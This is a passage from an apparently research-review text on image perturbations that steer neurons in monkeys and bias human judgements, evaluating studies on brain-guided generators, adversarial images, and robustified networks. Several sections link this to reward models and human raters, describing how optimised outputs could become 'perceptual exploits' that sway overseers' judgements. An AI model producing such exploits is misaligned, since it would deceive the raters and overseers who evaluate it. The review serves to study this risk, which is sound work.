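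This budget limits side effects on neurons, not changes to pixels. Gaziv and colleagues describe the altered photographs as nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but they judged this by eye and did not test how often viewers could tell the two apart.

In the first experiment, they altered 50 photographs to drive single sites in a group of seven. They give detailed results for three of the sites:

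| Site | Natural range, spikes per second | Average response to altered photographs | Average shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5 |

The first site's average response was 75% above the highest natural response in the set. The third site's average stayed within its natural range but was far above its usual response to the unaltered photographs. In each case, the untargeted sites typically changed little.

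Four further experiments used target patterns spread over several of ten sites. The average shift along the target was 2.7 standard deviations, or about two-thirds of a natural range. Side effects averaged about 1.1 standard deviations for a single photograph, at least twice the budget. Their direction varied between photographs, so averaging over the photographs reduced them to about 0.55. The shift of 2.7 probably overstates what the method achieves for an arbitrary pattern, because in three of the four experiments, eight of the ten targets were the patterns the network predicted would be easiest to produce. Only the fourth sampled its targets uniformly.

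The sixth experiment imitated the successive glances of natural viewing. The researchers photographed 12 scenes with a smartphone, cut eight smaller images from each, and showed these in sequence for about 180 milliseconds each, with gaps of 20 milliseconds. They altered the images to produce 11 patterns of activity at six sites that, side by side, would draw the MIT logo. The logo was recognisable in the recordings, and the average shift was 2.9 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 they reported for the standard procedure.

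The network consistently predicted larger effects than the recordings showed, with predictions of about 4 to 10 standard deviations depending on the target pattern, but it ranked the patterns from easy to hard fairly well. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that each animal's visual system may have peculiarities that a shared network can't capture, that the network may be a wrong model of vision, or that they may have fitted it to the sites inaccurately.

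They examined the fitting step in a simulation that used units from their own network as an artificial monkey. The underlying model was correct by construction, but the ratio of intended effect to side effects was still five times lower than predicted, even with far more images for fitting. One likely reason is that optimisation favours images whose effects the fit overestimates, as also happens when optimising against a reward model.

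The researchers also used the network to test whether one fixed pattern, added to any photograph, could produce a chosen shift. The network predicted almost no effect on average, so in the monkey experiments they gave each photograph its own perturbation and did not test fixed patterns. The network also predicted that seven standard Photoshop enhancements would have much weaker effects and larger side effects than the computed changes.

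If these predictions are right, an image generator would have to learn changes that depend on the picture to control IT activity this precisely. Adding the same faint pattern to every picture would not be enough. Despite the Photoshop result, enhancements could still change ratings, because a feature could please raters without producing a specific pattern of activity at ten sites.

### Brain measurements in people

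Most studies of healthy people measure brain activity from outside the head. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. Both combine the activity of large numbers of neurons, so neither can show the control of individual sites that researchers achieved in monkeys. Two recent projects used these methods to guide image generators, but much of their reported evidence comes from simulated brains.

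In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the EEG signal that an image would evoke, then searched for images whose predicted signal matched a target. The average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 at the best step of the search. The predictor replaced a human viewer throughout, so these scores measure predicted EEG, not recorded EEG. The best predictor's output correlated with real EEG at 0.34, close to the limit of about 0.39 set by noise in the recordings.

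They also ran a real-time experiment with ten people. Each participant memorised a picture for one minute, then saw other images for five seconds each. A computer compared the EEG evoked by each image with the target and used the result to choose or generate further images. The participants' ratings of how closely the images resembled the memorised picture rose over ten rounds. The EEG-based scores correlated with these ratings, but the researchers left four of the ten participants out of that analysis because of poor recordings and gave no numerical cut-off for excluding them.

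In a separate task, participants rated how positive each image made them feel, on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings, not EEG, guided the search. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60, which is evidence that a few rounds of human ratings can steer an image generator towards higher-rated images. Because the goal was to produce more positive images, the increase is not evidence of a perceptual exploit.

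In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used fMRI recordings from eight people, who had each viewed thousands of photographs, to fit models that predict brain responses to images. Their method adjusts a numerical description of an image, which a generator then turns into a picture. When they maximised the predicted response of an area that responds to faces, the pictures increasingly showed faces. For an area that responds to places, the pictures showed buildings and scenery. The researchers checked the predictions with a second model that had not guided the search, but both models learned from the same people's recordings, so they may share some errors. The researchers did not scan anyone looking at the generated pictures.

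They did scan people for another part of the study, which targeted the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion. Six new participants saw each of 325 images twice. These included photographs with high, low or near-zero predicted amygdala responses, and images generated from the near-zero photographs to raise or lower the response.

The images generated to raise the response produced a stronger response than the photographs they came from. They did not produce a stronger response than the 65 ordinary photographs with the highest predicted responses, picked from a pool of 72,000. The images generated to lower the response produced a slightly lower average response than the near-zero photographs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

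The guide model averaged over eight people and the images worked on six others, so the effect did not depend on one person's peculiarities. However, most of the images generated to raise the amygdala's response showed faces with strong expressions, often with open mouths and visible teeth, which any viewer could see and take into account.

Chen and colleagues also found that generated images drove some visual areas, including V4, more strongly than natural ones, whether the aim was to raise or lower the amygdala's response. They suggest that the generator's bright colours and textures may be responsible. A generator's style can thus affect the brain in ways unrelated to the optimisation target.

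### From firing rates to ratings

An image that makes neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex fire more does not necessarily get a higher rating, because a judgement also depends on other brain areas, memory and the rater's task. Gaziv and colleagues controlled the activity of about ten sites at a time in IT, which contains roughly 10 million neurons, and they caution that their results apply most safely to small groups like these. The monkeys only had to keep looking at a dot, so the experiments did not test whether the altered photographs looked different to them or led them to choose differently.

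The changes are faint, which makes their effect on judgement harder to predict. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity in IT may correspond to nearly the same percept, since a photograph can look almost the same while some sites fire far above their usual range. Some large neural effects might then have no influence on a rater's verdict. The researchers also speculate that altered activity in IT could affect connected areas such as the amygdala without disturbing ordinary perception, which could allow an influence that the viewer doesn't notice. Their recordings can't distinguish these possibilities, although the same laboratory has reported separately that computed perturbations can change what people say they see.

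Ordinary AI training has no neural recordings, so it cannot optimise for the activity of a particular neural site. It does have ratings, which can replace the recordings in both kinds of experiment. A reward model trained on ratings corresponds to the network that Bashivan and colleagues fitted to recorded responses. A system that collected new ratings after each round would be closer to XDream, with a person's score in place of a neuron's response. Optimising for ratings also means that developers don't have to guess which neurons influence a judgement.

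The search is harder in ordinary training, which can't adjust each image separately. Gaziv and colleagues adjusted each photograph in about 5,000 small steps, using a network fitted to one animal's sites the night before. Wang and Ponce's searches are a closer comparison, because the generators limited which images they could reach. With the realistic generator, those searches still raised firing at most of the IT sites, so restricting images to natural-looking ones would not by itself prevent strong neural effects.

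Viewing conditions differ too. The monkeys saw most images for a tenth of a second while holding their gaze still, and saw each image for less than a fifth of a second when the experiment imitated natural viewing. Raters look for longer, and a change in the first response might fade in that time, or it might persist because the image continues to evoke it. Finding out requires showing people altered images and asking what they see or which they would choose.

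## Behavioural experiments: small image perturbations that bias human judgements

It is hard to measure whether a slight change to a photograph influences people's judgements, because someone shown an altered photograph of a vase still sees a vase and usually answers accordingly. Researchers avoid this problem either by showing the image so briefly that people make mistakes, or by showing two altered versions of one photograph and asking which looks more like a different object.

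### Images shown for 63 milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked 38 people to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, and broccoli from cabbage. For each photograph, the researchers computed a perturbation that pushed ten object-recognition networks towards the other category, for example from cat to dog. They kept only images that fooled all ten, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. They also placed a simulated retina in front of each network, which blurred the image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. Without the blur, the perturbation might have relied on fine detail that people cannot see away from the centre of their gaze.

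Each pixel could change by up to 32 of the 255 intensity levels. A change of this size is visible on a screen and larger than in most attacks on networks. The researchers judged that a person with unlimited time would still name the original object.

Each participant looked at a cross on the screen, and then the image appeared for about 63 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, followed for 20 milliseconds each. They cut short the brain's processing of the image. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People made mistakes under these conditions even with unaltered photographs, so a weak influence could change the error rate.

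More errors would not show that a perturbation had pushed people towards "dog", because any added noise makes a brief image harder to recognise. The researchers therefore also tested each perturbation upside down. A flipped perturbation has the same size and much the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two networks that had played no part in computing it on at most 1.5% of images, while the upright perturbation succeeded against them on 57% to 89%. People, too, made more errors with the upright version:

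| Categories | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered photographs | Less accurate than with flipped perturbation | Upright against flipped, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | p < 0.001 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | p = 0.05 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | p < 0.001 |

The flipped control does not rule out one other explanation. An upright perturbation might cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one falls on less important parts of the picture. People would then make more errors with the upright perturbation because the cat was harder to see, not because it looked like a dog.

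A condition with no correct option deals with this problem. Participants saw, for instance, an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards either "cat" or "dog", and had to choose between those two answers. Obscuring the aeroplane would not favour either answer, but people still chose the targeted category significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for the vegetables. The perturbation budget in this condition was slightly larger, at 40 levels.

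Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) present the flipped-control comparison again as Experiment 1 of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The participant counts match those in the 2018 paper, and the data statement confirms that the experiment first appeared there, so the two reports are not independent evidence. The 2023 paper adds an estimate of the effect's size, with an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher for upright perturbations than for flipped ones (95% confidence interval).

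### Pairs of images viewed without a time limit

For their new experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and reduced the budgets to 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Participants worked online and saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side until they chose one. Each person completed 104 trials, eight of which were attention checks with an obvious answer, such as an ordinary dog next to an ordinary cat. Screens and viewing distances varied, so the researchers computed perturbations that would still work on the networks after the image had been rotated, shrunk or shifted.

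The table uses "cat" as the example, though each experiment had four target categories or pairs of categories. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices were above 50%.

| Experiment | People | The two images | Preferred image | Points above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat, altered to be more or less cat-like to networks | The more cat-like | 3–5 |
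| 3 | 396 | Another object, with a perturbation towards "cat" or its mirror image | The one perturbed towards "cat" | 5–7 |
| 4 | 389 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | The one that matched the question | 5–7 |
| 5 | 396 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" using two kinds of network | The one from self-attention networks | 10–13 |

In Experiment 2, people judged which of two cats looked more like a cat, but a perturbation could make a cat look less cat-like simply by blurring it. Experiment 3 used a mirrored perturbation for comparison. Mirroring keeps the perturbation's size and statistics the same, so general image damage is a less likely explanation for people's choices. The images perturbed towards "cat" did look more distorted than those with the mirrored perturbation, but a further test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

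Experiment 4 has the best control. Participants saw the same kind of pair in alternating blocks, and had to pick the more cat-like image in one block and the more truck-like image in the next. Anyone who favoured the sharper or the more distorted image would pick it under both questions, and would average 50%. Participants' choices changed with the question, so the perturbations must have carried some information about the category. The drawback of this design is that the task is strange. Participants might have to decide which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, and they may not all have understood that in the same way.

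Veerabadran and colleagues also found no sign that a few unusual images produced the effect in Experiment 4, or that more noticeable perturbations worked better. Images that influenced people more also tended to have more influence on a network that was not used to make them, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29.

Experiment 5 compared convolutional and self-attention networks as guide models. Convolutional networks build up their analysis from small neighbouring regions, whereas self-attention networks can relate any part of an image to any other. In a separate version of Experiment 4, people's choices agreed with perturbations from convolutional networks on 51.5% of trials and with those from self-attention networks on 52.5%, a difference that was not significant. In Experiment 5, which compared the two directly, people clearly preferred the self-attention version. Those perturbations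 contained more edges and tended to follow the contours of the original picture, and people favoured the image with stronger edges slightly more often. Some of the influence may therefore come from faint shapes that a viewer could in principle notice, rather than from a pattern that only a network can detect.

Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that the simulated retina was important for transfer to people, but the later team could not detect a reliable benefit from it.

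### Why "more like a cat" is not "a cat"

Even a perturbation budget of 2 levels produced a reliable bias in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. At that budget in Experiment 4, people's choices followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the images. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

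A simple model of choice shows how far apart these figures are, and why the question matters so much. Suppose a person compares the evidence for two answers, and that this comparison contains random, normally distributed noise. Let $m$ be the average lead of one answer over the other, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The probability of choosing that answer is

$$P = \Phi(m)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A rate of 52% corresponds to a lead of 0.05, and 85.3% to a lead of 1.05. By this measure, the perturbation moved the network about twenty times as far as it moved people.

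Suppose that a clear photograph of a vase gives "vase" a lead of 3 over "cat", and that a perturbation reduces this lead by 0.05. The chance of calling the vase a cat rises from 0.13% to 0.16%, a change that an experiment would rarely detect. If a brief glimpse cuts the lead to 1, the same perturbation raises the chance from 15.9% to 17.1%. When two versions of the vase appear side by side, the vase's contribution cancels out, so the perturbation shifts choices by 2 percentage points.

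The leads of 3 and 1 are invented, and a perturbation may not have the same strength in every task. But the model fits another result from Veerabadran and colleagues. When people named the object in a single altered image, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16 levels, although perturbations of that size had biased choices between two images. Participants in the pair experiments had to choose between nearly tied options, so a weak signal could change some of their choices without making them mistake an omelette for a cat.

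Raters who compare two outputs face a task similar to the one in these experiments. A slight perceptual bias will rarely change their verdict when one picture is plainly better, but it may when the two are almost equally good, and small biases can add up over many raters. The experiments do not establish that this happens, because participants judged which category an image resembled, not which image was better. Both teams raise the possibility that a perturbation could make a politician's face look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested it.

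### The dispute over fooling images

Psychologists have used fooling images to debate how much people agree with networks about what an image resembles. These images look like abstract patterns or static to people, but a network confidently assigns them to familiar categories. They are far from subtle, so they provide little evidence about hidden changes to a photograph, but they do show how strongly a forced choice can shape people's answers.

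In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments on five sets of images that earlier researchers had made to fool networks. In the first, participants saw 48 abstract images and guessed which of two labels, such as "bagel" or "pinwheel", a network called AlexNet had given each one. They picked the network's label on 74% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels for every image, and 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. When a new group was instead asked "What is this?", 90% did so.

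Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages measure how many people beat chance, not how often they agreed with the network. Someone guessing among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with at least two matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one. Guessing gives two or more matches 26% of the time and exactly one 37% of the time, so a group guessing at random would score about 45%. The actual participants agreed with the network on about 10% of images, five times the chance rate of 2%, but none of the 335 matched it on even half the images.

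Dujmović and colleagues then tested where the remaining agreement came from. They took ten of the images and varied the labels offered as alternatives to the network's. When the alternatives were drawn at random from the original set, people chose the network's label for 49.8% of the images. When the alternatives also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had classified as a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network remained more than 99% confident even with those alternatives available.

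Agreement also depended on which image represented a category. In a second experiment, people agreed with the network well above chance for the most recognisable image of each category, and below chance for the least recognisable. The team's own static-like images produced no agreement. Images that fooled several networks produced no more agreement between people and networks. In one set, two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the other labels suited the picture.

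The two sets of results are compatible. People can see that a picture is orange and curved, and they use this to rule out unsuitable labels. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. Their evidence supports the weaker claim of resemblance, and Dujmović and colleagues show that even this resemblance is often not enough for people to identify the network's answer. Interpreting a high agreement rate in a forced choice therefore requires knowing which options people were given.

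Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could decipher the tiny, image-wide changes typical of attacks on networks, even in a forced choice. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran roughly that test in their Experiment 4, and the 52% result suggests that people can pick up a trace of the targeted category. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the bias Elsayed and colleagues found is real but stress that it is small. Human accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points on images that networks misclassified with high confidence.

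### Where people and networks diverge

Brain responses to perturbed images also mostly resemble responses to the original photographs. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, scanned three people with fMRI, including one member of the research team. The participants saw 40 photographs, 40 perturbed versions that AlexNet misclassified, and 40 noise images that AlexNet assigned to the same categories as the photographs. Each image appeared for two seconds.

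For each set, the researchers measured how much brain activity differed between every pair of images, then checked whether the pairs that differed most in one set also differed most in another. In visual areas V1 through V4 and an object-sensitive area further along, the pattern for the perturbed photographs resembled the pattern for the originals, while the pattern for the noise images showed little resemblance. All five areas therefore grouped the images much as people see them, whereas AlexNet's final outputs grouped the noise images with the original photographs and separated the perturbed ones.

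This result is compatible with a small behavioural bias. The analysis compared the overall arrangement of 40 images, so it could easily have missed a slight shift of each image towards a wrong category. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a 2019 fMRI study by Han and colleagues, in which early visual areas responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. This suggests that the brain registers something about the perturbations.

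A more recent experiment tested robustified networks, which might be expected to classify images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used the image generator BigGAN to search for pictures on which two such networks disagreed, for instance where one answered "lion" and the other "race car". Because these were new images and not slightly altered photographs, the work is not a replication of the small-perturbation experiments. Sixty people each judged 168 of the 1,008 pictures, choosing between the two networks' answers with no time limit.

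Each of the four networks matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed around it. The average over all four had to be 50%, because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two competing networks, but one network could still have done much better than the others. None did. According to the researchers' simulation, a network that categorised images as people do would have matched about 86% of choices, and the others would have fallen below half. The majority view of the other participants also predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

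Seventeen other robustified networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that better resisted small perturbations did not agree noticeably more with people.

Optimising an image against one network thus tends to find that network's peculiarities, which people do not share. Other networks also shared these peculiarities less, which helps explain why Elsayed and colleagues computed their perturbations on ten networks at once. A perturbation that fools all ten is less likely to depend on one network's quirks.

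### Which effects need time pressure

Elsayed and colleagues reported that people with no time limit were generally not fooled, but their evidence for this was informal. They invited readers to look at the example images, and they asked 13 participants by email about one spider image that people had often taken for a snake when it was shown briefly. In the experiment itself, when no answer option was correct, the bias was significant among faster answers but not slower ones.

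Viewing time may matter because the visual system has many feedback connections, which run back from later areas to earlier ones or sideways within an area, and a brief, masked image leaves little time to use them. The networks in the 2018 experiment had no such feedback. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why unhurried viewers seemed immune. Feedback may protect people from adversarial perturbations in general, or people may remain vulnerable to perturbations that researchers cannot find using networks without feedback. If the second explanation is right, a guide model fitted to the judgements of unhurried people might do better.

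In a follow-up, Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the task with images of cats and dogs, no time limit and 50 online participants. People misidentified 13.5% of images with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. The 4.6-point gap is within the 4 to 9 points estimated for brief viewing. Most images still fooled nobody, but the extra errors persisted when people had time. The researchers think the upright perturbations, at 32 levels, may have hidden useful details. If so, this probably also explains some of the errors in the timed experiment, but not the bias when neither answer was correct.

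Unhurried people can also misidentify pictures after much smaller changes, at least when the pictures are tiny. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) altered 10,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of pictures only 32 pixels wide and high. They changed the images by up to 8 levels, using a robustified network as the guide model. Three members of the team then examined the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong, and were about 25% less accurate on these than on the unaltered versions. In roughly 280 cases, most of them gave the same wrong answer as the network.

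The judgements of three viewers from the research team are weak evidence. In a picture this small, a few changed pixels can redraw an animal's head, so some of these images had arguably become pictures of something else, in which case the viewers made no mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases at the same perturbation budget, including a house that observers mostly took for a road. Perturbations made with robustified networks have also had larger effects on human judgements of full-sized photographs.

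Time pressure therefore matters most when a perturbation made with ordinary networks has to override what a full-sized photograph plainly shows. It isn't needed to bias a choice between two nearly identical images, since participants in the pair experiments could look for as long as they liked, though some may have answered after a glance. Requiring people to study each pair for a minute would show whether the bias survives a careful rater's attention. An independent team would be well placed to run that test, because everyone who co-wrote the 2018 paper also co-wrote the 2023 one.

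## Behavioural experiments: perturbations that change what people report seeing

Perturbations computed on ordinary networks shift people's choices by a few percentage points. Researchers using robustified networks as guides have made most viewers name a different animal. Their perturbations are visible, so viewers may have misjudged the picture or correctly reported that it now showed something else.

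### Why robustified networks are better guides

To change a network's answer, a computer calculates the gradient, which is how much a category's score would rise if each number in the image increased slightly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that an ordinary network's gradient looked like noise, while a robustified network's gradient followed features that people can see. Large changes along the ordinary network's gradient made a picture noisier, but large changes along the robustified network's gradient gave it recognisable features of another category. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found the same with networks that gain robustness by averaging their answers over noisy copies of an image, so adversarial training is not the only way to get meaningful gradients.

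An intuitive explanation is that adversarial training stops the network from relying on faint patterns, because a small perturbation can erase them. The network has to use larger features instead, such as the shape of an ear. Changing its answer then means changing those features, which people also use.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made a related idea precise. Realistic pictures are a tiny part of all possible pictures, and the researchers treat them as a smooth surface in the space of pixel values. A small step along the surface leads to another realistic picture, and a step off it leads to an unrealistic one. Let $f$ be the network's score, $g$ its gradient and $g_{\text{off}}$ the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Add a little random noise $u$ to a picture $x$, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of the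 noise that points off the surface. Then

$$\frac{E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The left side is the share of the network's sensitivity that concerns unrealistic changes. If the gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 4 off it, that share is 16/25, or 64%. If training shrinks the off-surface length to 1, the share falls to 10%, and the gradient points mostly towards other realistic pictures.

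Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the network keeps the sensitivity it needs to tell cats from dogs in real pictures. Too much robustness can remove that useful sensitivity too. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise a link to human perception. They measured how closely gradients resembled those of image generators, but did not ask people to judge the gradients.

The same contrast appears in networks fitted to predict activity in brain regions. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025), researchers computed small changes to images that should alter a region's response. Robustified models produced interpretable changes that suited the region's known function, whereas ordinary models produced changes that were not visible. The researchers intended to use these images in later experiments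 on people.

### Nine animals in a fifth of a second

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robustified networks to change what people report seeing, two years before Gaziv and colleagues used one to control neurons in monkeys. They recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 200. Participants then chose from nine categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect), with no time limit.

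The researchers computed perturbations on four versions of one network, one ordinary and three trained to resist perturbations with total budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some perturbations pushed a picture away from its original category without a chosen target, while others pushed it towards one of the eight other animals.

Online participants don't always pay attention, so each session included trials with a plain blue circle or triangle. Anyone who got these wrong was presumably answering at random. If a participant answers at random on a share $\gamma$ of trials, and would otherwise choose the target with probability $p$, the observed rate is

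$$\hat p = (1-\gamma)\,p + \frac{\gamma}{9}$$

The researchers solved this for $p$. The average lapse rate was only 4.9%, so the correction made little difference.

When the network trained at a budget of 3 guided the perturbations and the perturbation budget was 30, people reported a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time. They misidentified only 11.6% of unaltered pictures, an average of about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong answers. Comparing the 60% with the 11% expected from guessing among nine options therefore understates the effect.

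Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect at the same budgets, and neither did blending in part of a photograph of the target animal. A moderate amount of robustness worked best, as the theory would suggest. The network trained at a budget of 1 worked less well than the one trained at 3. The network trained at 10 reached about the same 60% for targeted changes but was less effective at moving people away from the original category.

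The method also worked on photographs from other collections. Targeted changes succeeded 51% of the time on pictures of the same animals from other sources, and 55% on miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media. Some perturbations combined features of two animals in one picture, and participants often divided their answers between the two.

The supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, describes a test of untargeted perturbations with a budget of 20 at viewing times from 17 to 800 milliseconds. Between 100 and 800 milliseconds, the share of reports outside the original category hardly changed. The effect therefore doesn't need the very brief, masked viewing used in the 2018 experiment on cats and dogs. However, 800 milliseconds is much less than the minute a rater may spend on a comparison.

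### How large the changes were

Pixel values in this experiment run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible total change, from an all-black picture to an all-white one, is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$. A total change of 30, spread evenly, alters each value by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 255 \approx 20 \text{ levels}$$

out of 255. A change of this size is visible, and the actual perturbations concentrate it in some places, where it is larger. Gaziv and colleagues call the budget low because two typical photographs are about 130 apart, and because random noise of the same total size barely affected people. Their error rate with such noise was 13.4%, close to the 11.6% for clean pictures.

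Earlier experiments limited how much each value could change, not the total change. Veerabadran and colleagues used limits as low as 2 levels. The brief-viewing experiment first described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) allowed 32 levels. The table converts these limits for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Perturbation | Levels per value | Total change | Effect on people |
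|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | At most 2 | At most 3 | 52% of choices between two images followed it |
| Gaziv and colleagues | About 20 if even | 30 | About 90% of reports left the original category |
| Elsayed and colleagues | At most 32 | At most 49 | 4–9 points more errors than with a flipped perturbation |

The tasks differ too much to compare the effects directly, but perturbation size alone clearly can't explain them. The 32-level budget allowed a larger total change than the budget of 30 but produced a much weaker effect. The comparison within the 2023 experiment is better evidence, because ordinary and robustified guides had the same budget and only the robustified ones worked.

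The 90% result is also weak evidence about nearly invisible changes. The best guide had been trained to resist perturbations with a total change of 3, or about 2 levels per value, so it is poorly suited to finding fainter ones. With this guide, people began to choose the target animal more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, or 6 levels per value.

### What a good guide needs to share with people

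These results may seem to conflict with those of Reznik and colleagues, who found that four robustified networks matched people's choices only at chance level on pictures designed to make the networks disagree. Even when participants said they were certain, each network agreed with them only 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority view of other participants agreed with them about 93% of the time.

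The results differ because the two searches looked for different things. Gaziv and colleagues started from a photograph and looked for changes that made one network classify it strongly as one animal. Reznik and colleagues looked for pictures that two networks classified differently, which favours pictures that exploit the peculiarities of each network. Their search could also move far from the training photographs, and robust training controls a network's answers only close to those photographs. A network can therefore guide a search to changes that affect people even if it classifies many other pictures differently from people. Gaziv and colleagues also found that perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to affect people as to affect a robustified network.

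The same reasoning could apply to reward models, although this is an inference from experiments on classifiers. Making a reward model more robust should remove many exploits that work only on the model, but those that remain may be more likely to work on human raters.

### Fooled, or shown a different animal?

If a perturbation gives a dog a beak and feathers, a viewer who answers "bird" may be describing the picture correctly. Gaziv and colleagues counted such answers as errors because they compared each answer with the label of the original photograph. Whether "bird" is an error depends on whether the question is about the original photograph or the altered picture.

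What the picture looks like depends on how people see it. One hurried viewer can still be wrong about this, if other people, or the same person after a longer look, would answer differently. But if nearly everyone keeps saying that it looks like a bird, then it does look like a bird. The photo was still taken of a dog, so anyone who says that a bird was in front of the camera is wrong.

Elsayed and colleagues addressed this problem in the first version of their paper. They pointed out that an adversarial example must cause a mistake, but need not be invisible or produce an answer that people disagree with. If either were required, adversarial examples for people could not exist. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have an answer that doesn't depend on human judgement. For altered photographs, the researchers used the label people had given the original and assumed that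 a small perturbation could not change the true category.

That assumption is doubtful for larger changes guided by robustified networks. Elsayed and colleagues themselves presented a picture of a cat altered to look like a dog even on long viewing, although the cat's whiskers and the outline of its head were still visible. They warned that a perturbation with features people recognise might be closer to fooling people, or might simply make the image more like a real picture of the new category.

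Even a small perturbation budget does not guarantee that people will still see the original object. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes that altered a picture's category according to human labellers, while robust networks kept their original answers and so were wrong. In their study of tiny pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 altered images as invalid because viewers could not reliably find the original object in them. They treated this as a fault in the test, and removing those images raised their network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

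The viewing-time results suggest that the pictures themselves had changed. If haste had misled people, more time should have brought them back to the original animal, but viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds did not. A stricter test would let people study the picture for a minute, or ask them what the original photograph had shown. Even if the pictures had changed, the network's edits were unusually efficient, since random noise and blending had little effect at the same budget.

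For a rater, the distinction depends on the task. If a user asks an image generator for a bird and gets a picture that everyone sees as a bird, the request has been met. An overseer who must decide whether a robot is holding an object, or whether a photographed mole is cancerous, is judging a fact for which the picture is only evidence. Everyone can agree about such a fact and still be wrong, and an output that changes the appearance without changing the fact is a perceptual exploit.

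### Using the same method to teach

Researchers have also used robustified networks to make people more accurate on tasks where the correct labels don't depend on the participants. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered animal photographs to strengthen the evidence for the correct category. When pictures appeared for only 17 milliseconds, people picked the correct animal from 16 options 75% of the time with the originals and 84% of the time with pictures altered at a total perturbation budget of 20. Three standard enhancement tools, which adjust properties such as contrast and lighting, altered the pictures more on average but didn't significantly change accuracy.

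The team then taught novices to recognise four kinds of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy and precancerous colon tissue. Participants saw 128 training pictures and learned the correct answer after each. Some participants started with easier pictures, which a network had also enhanced. The enhancement halved after each block of 16 and stopped after the sixth block. The final test used 40 unaltered pictures chosen at random, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the network's edits.

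| Training | Moths, correct | Skin lesions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced pictures only, strongest first | 58% | 45% |
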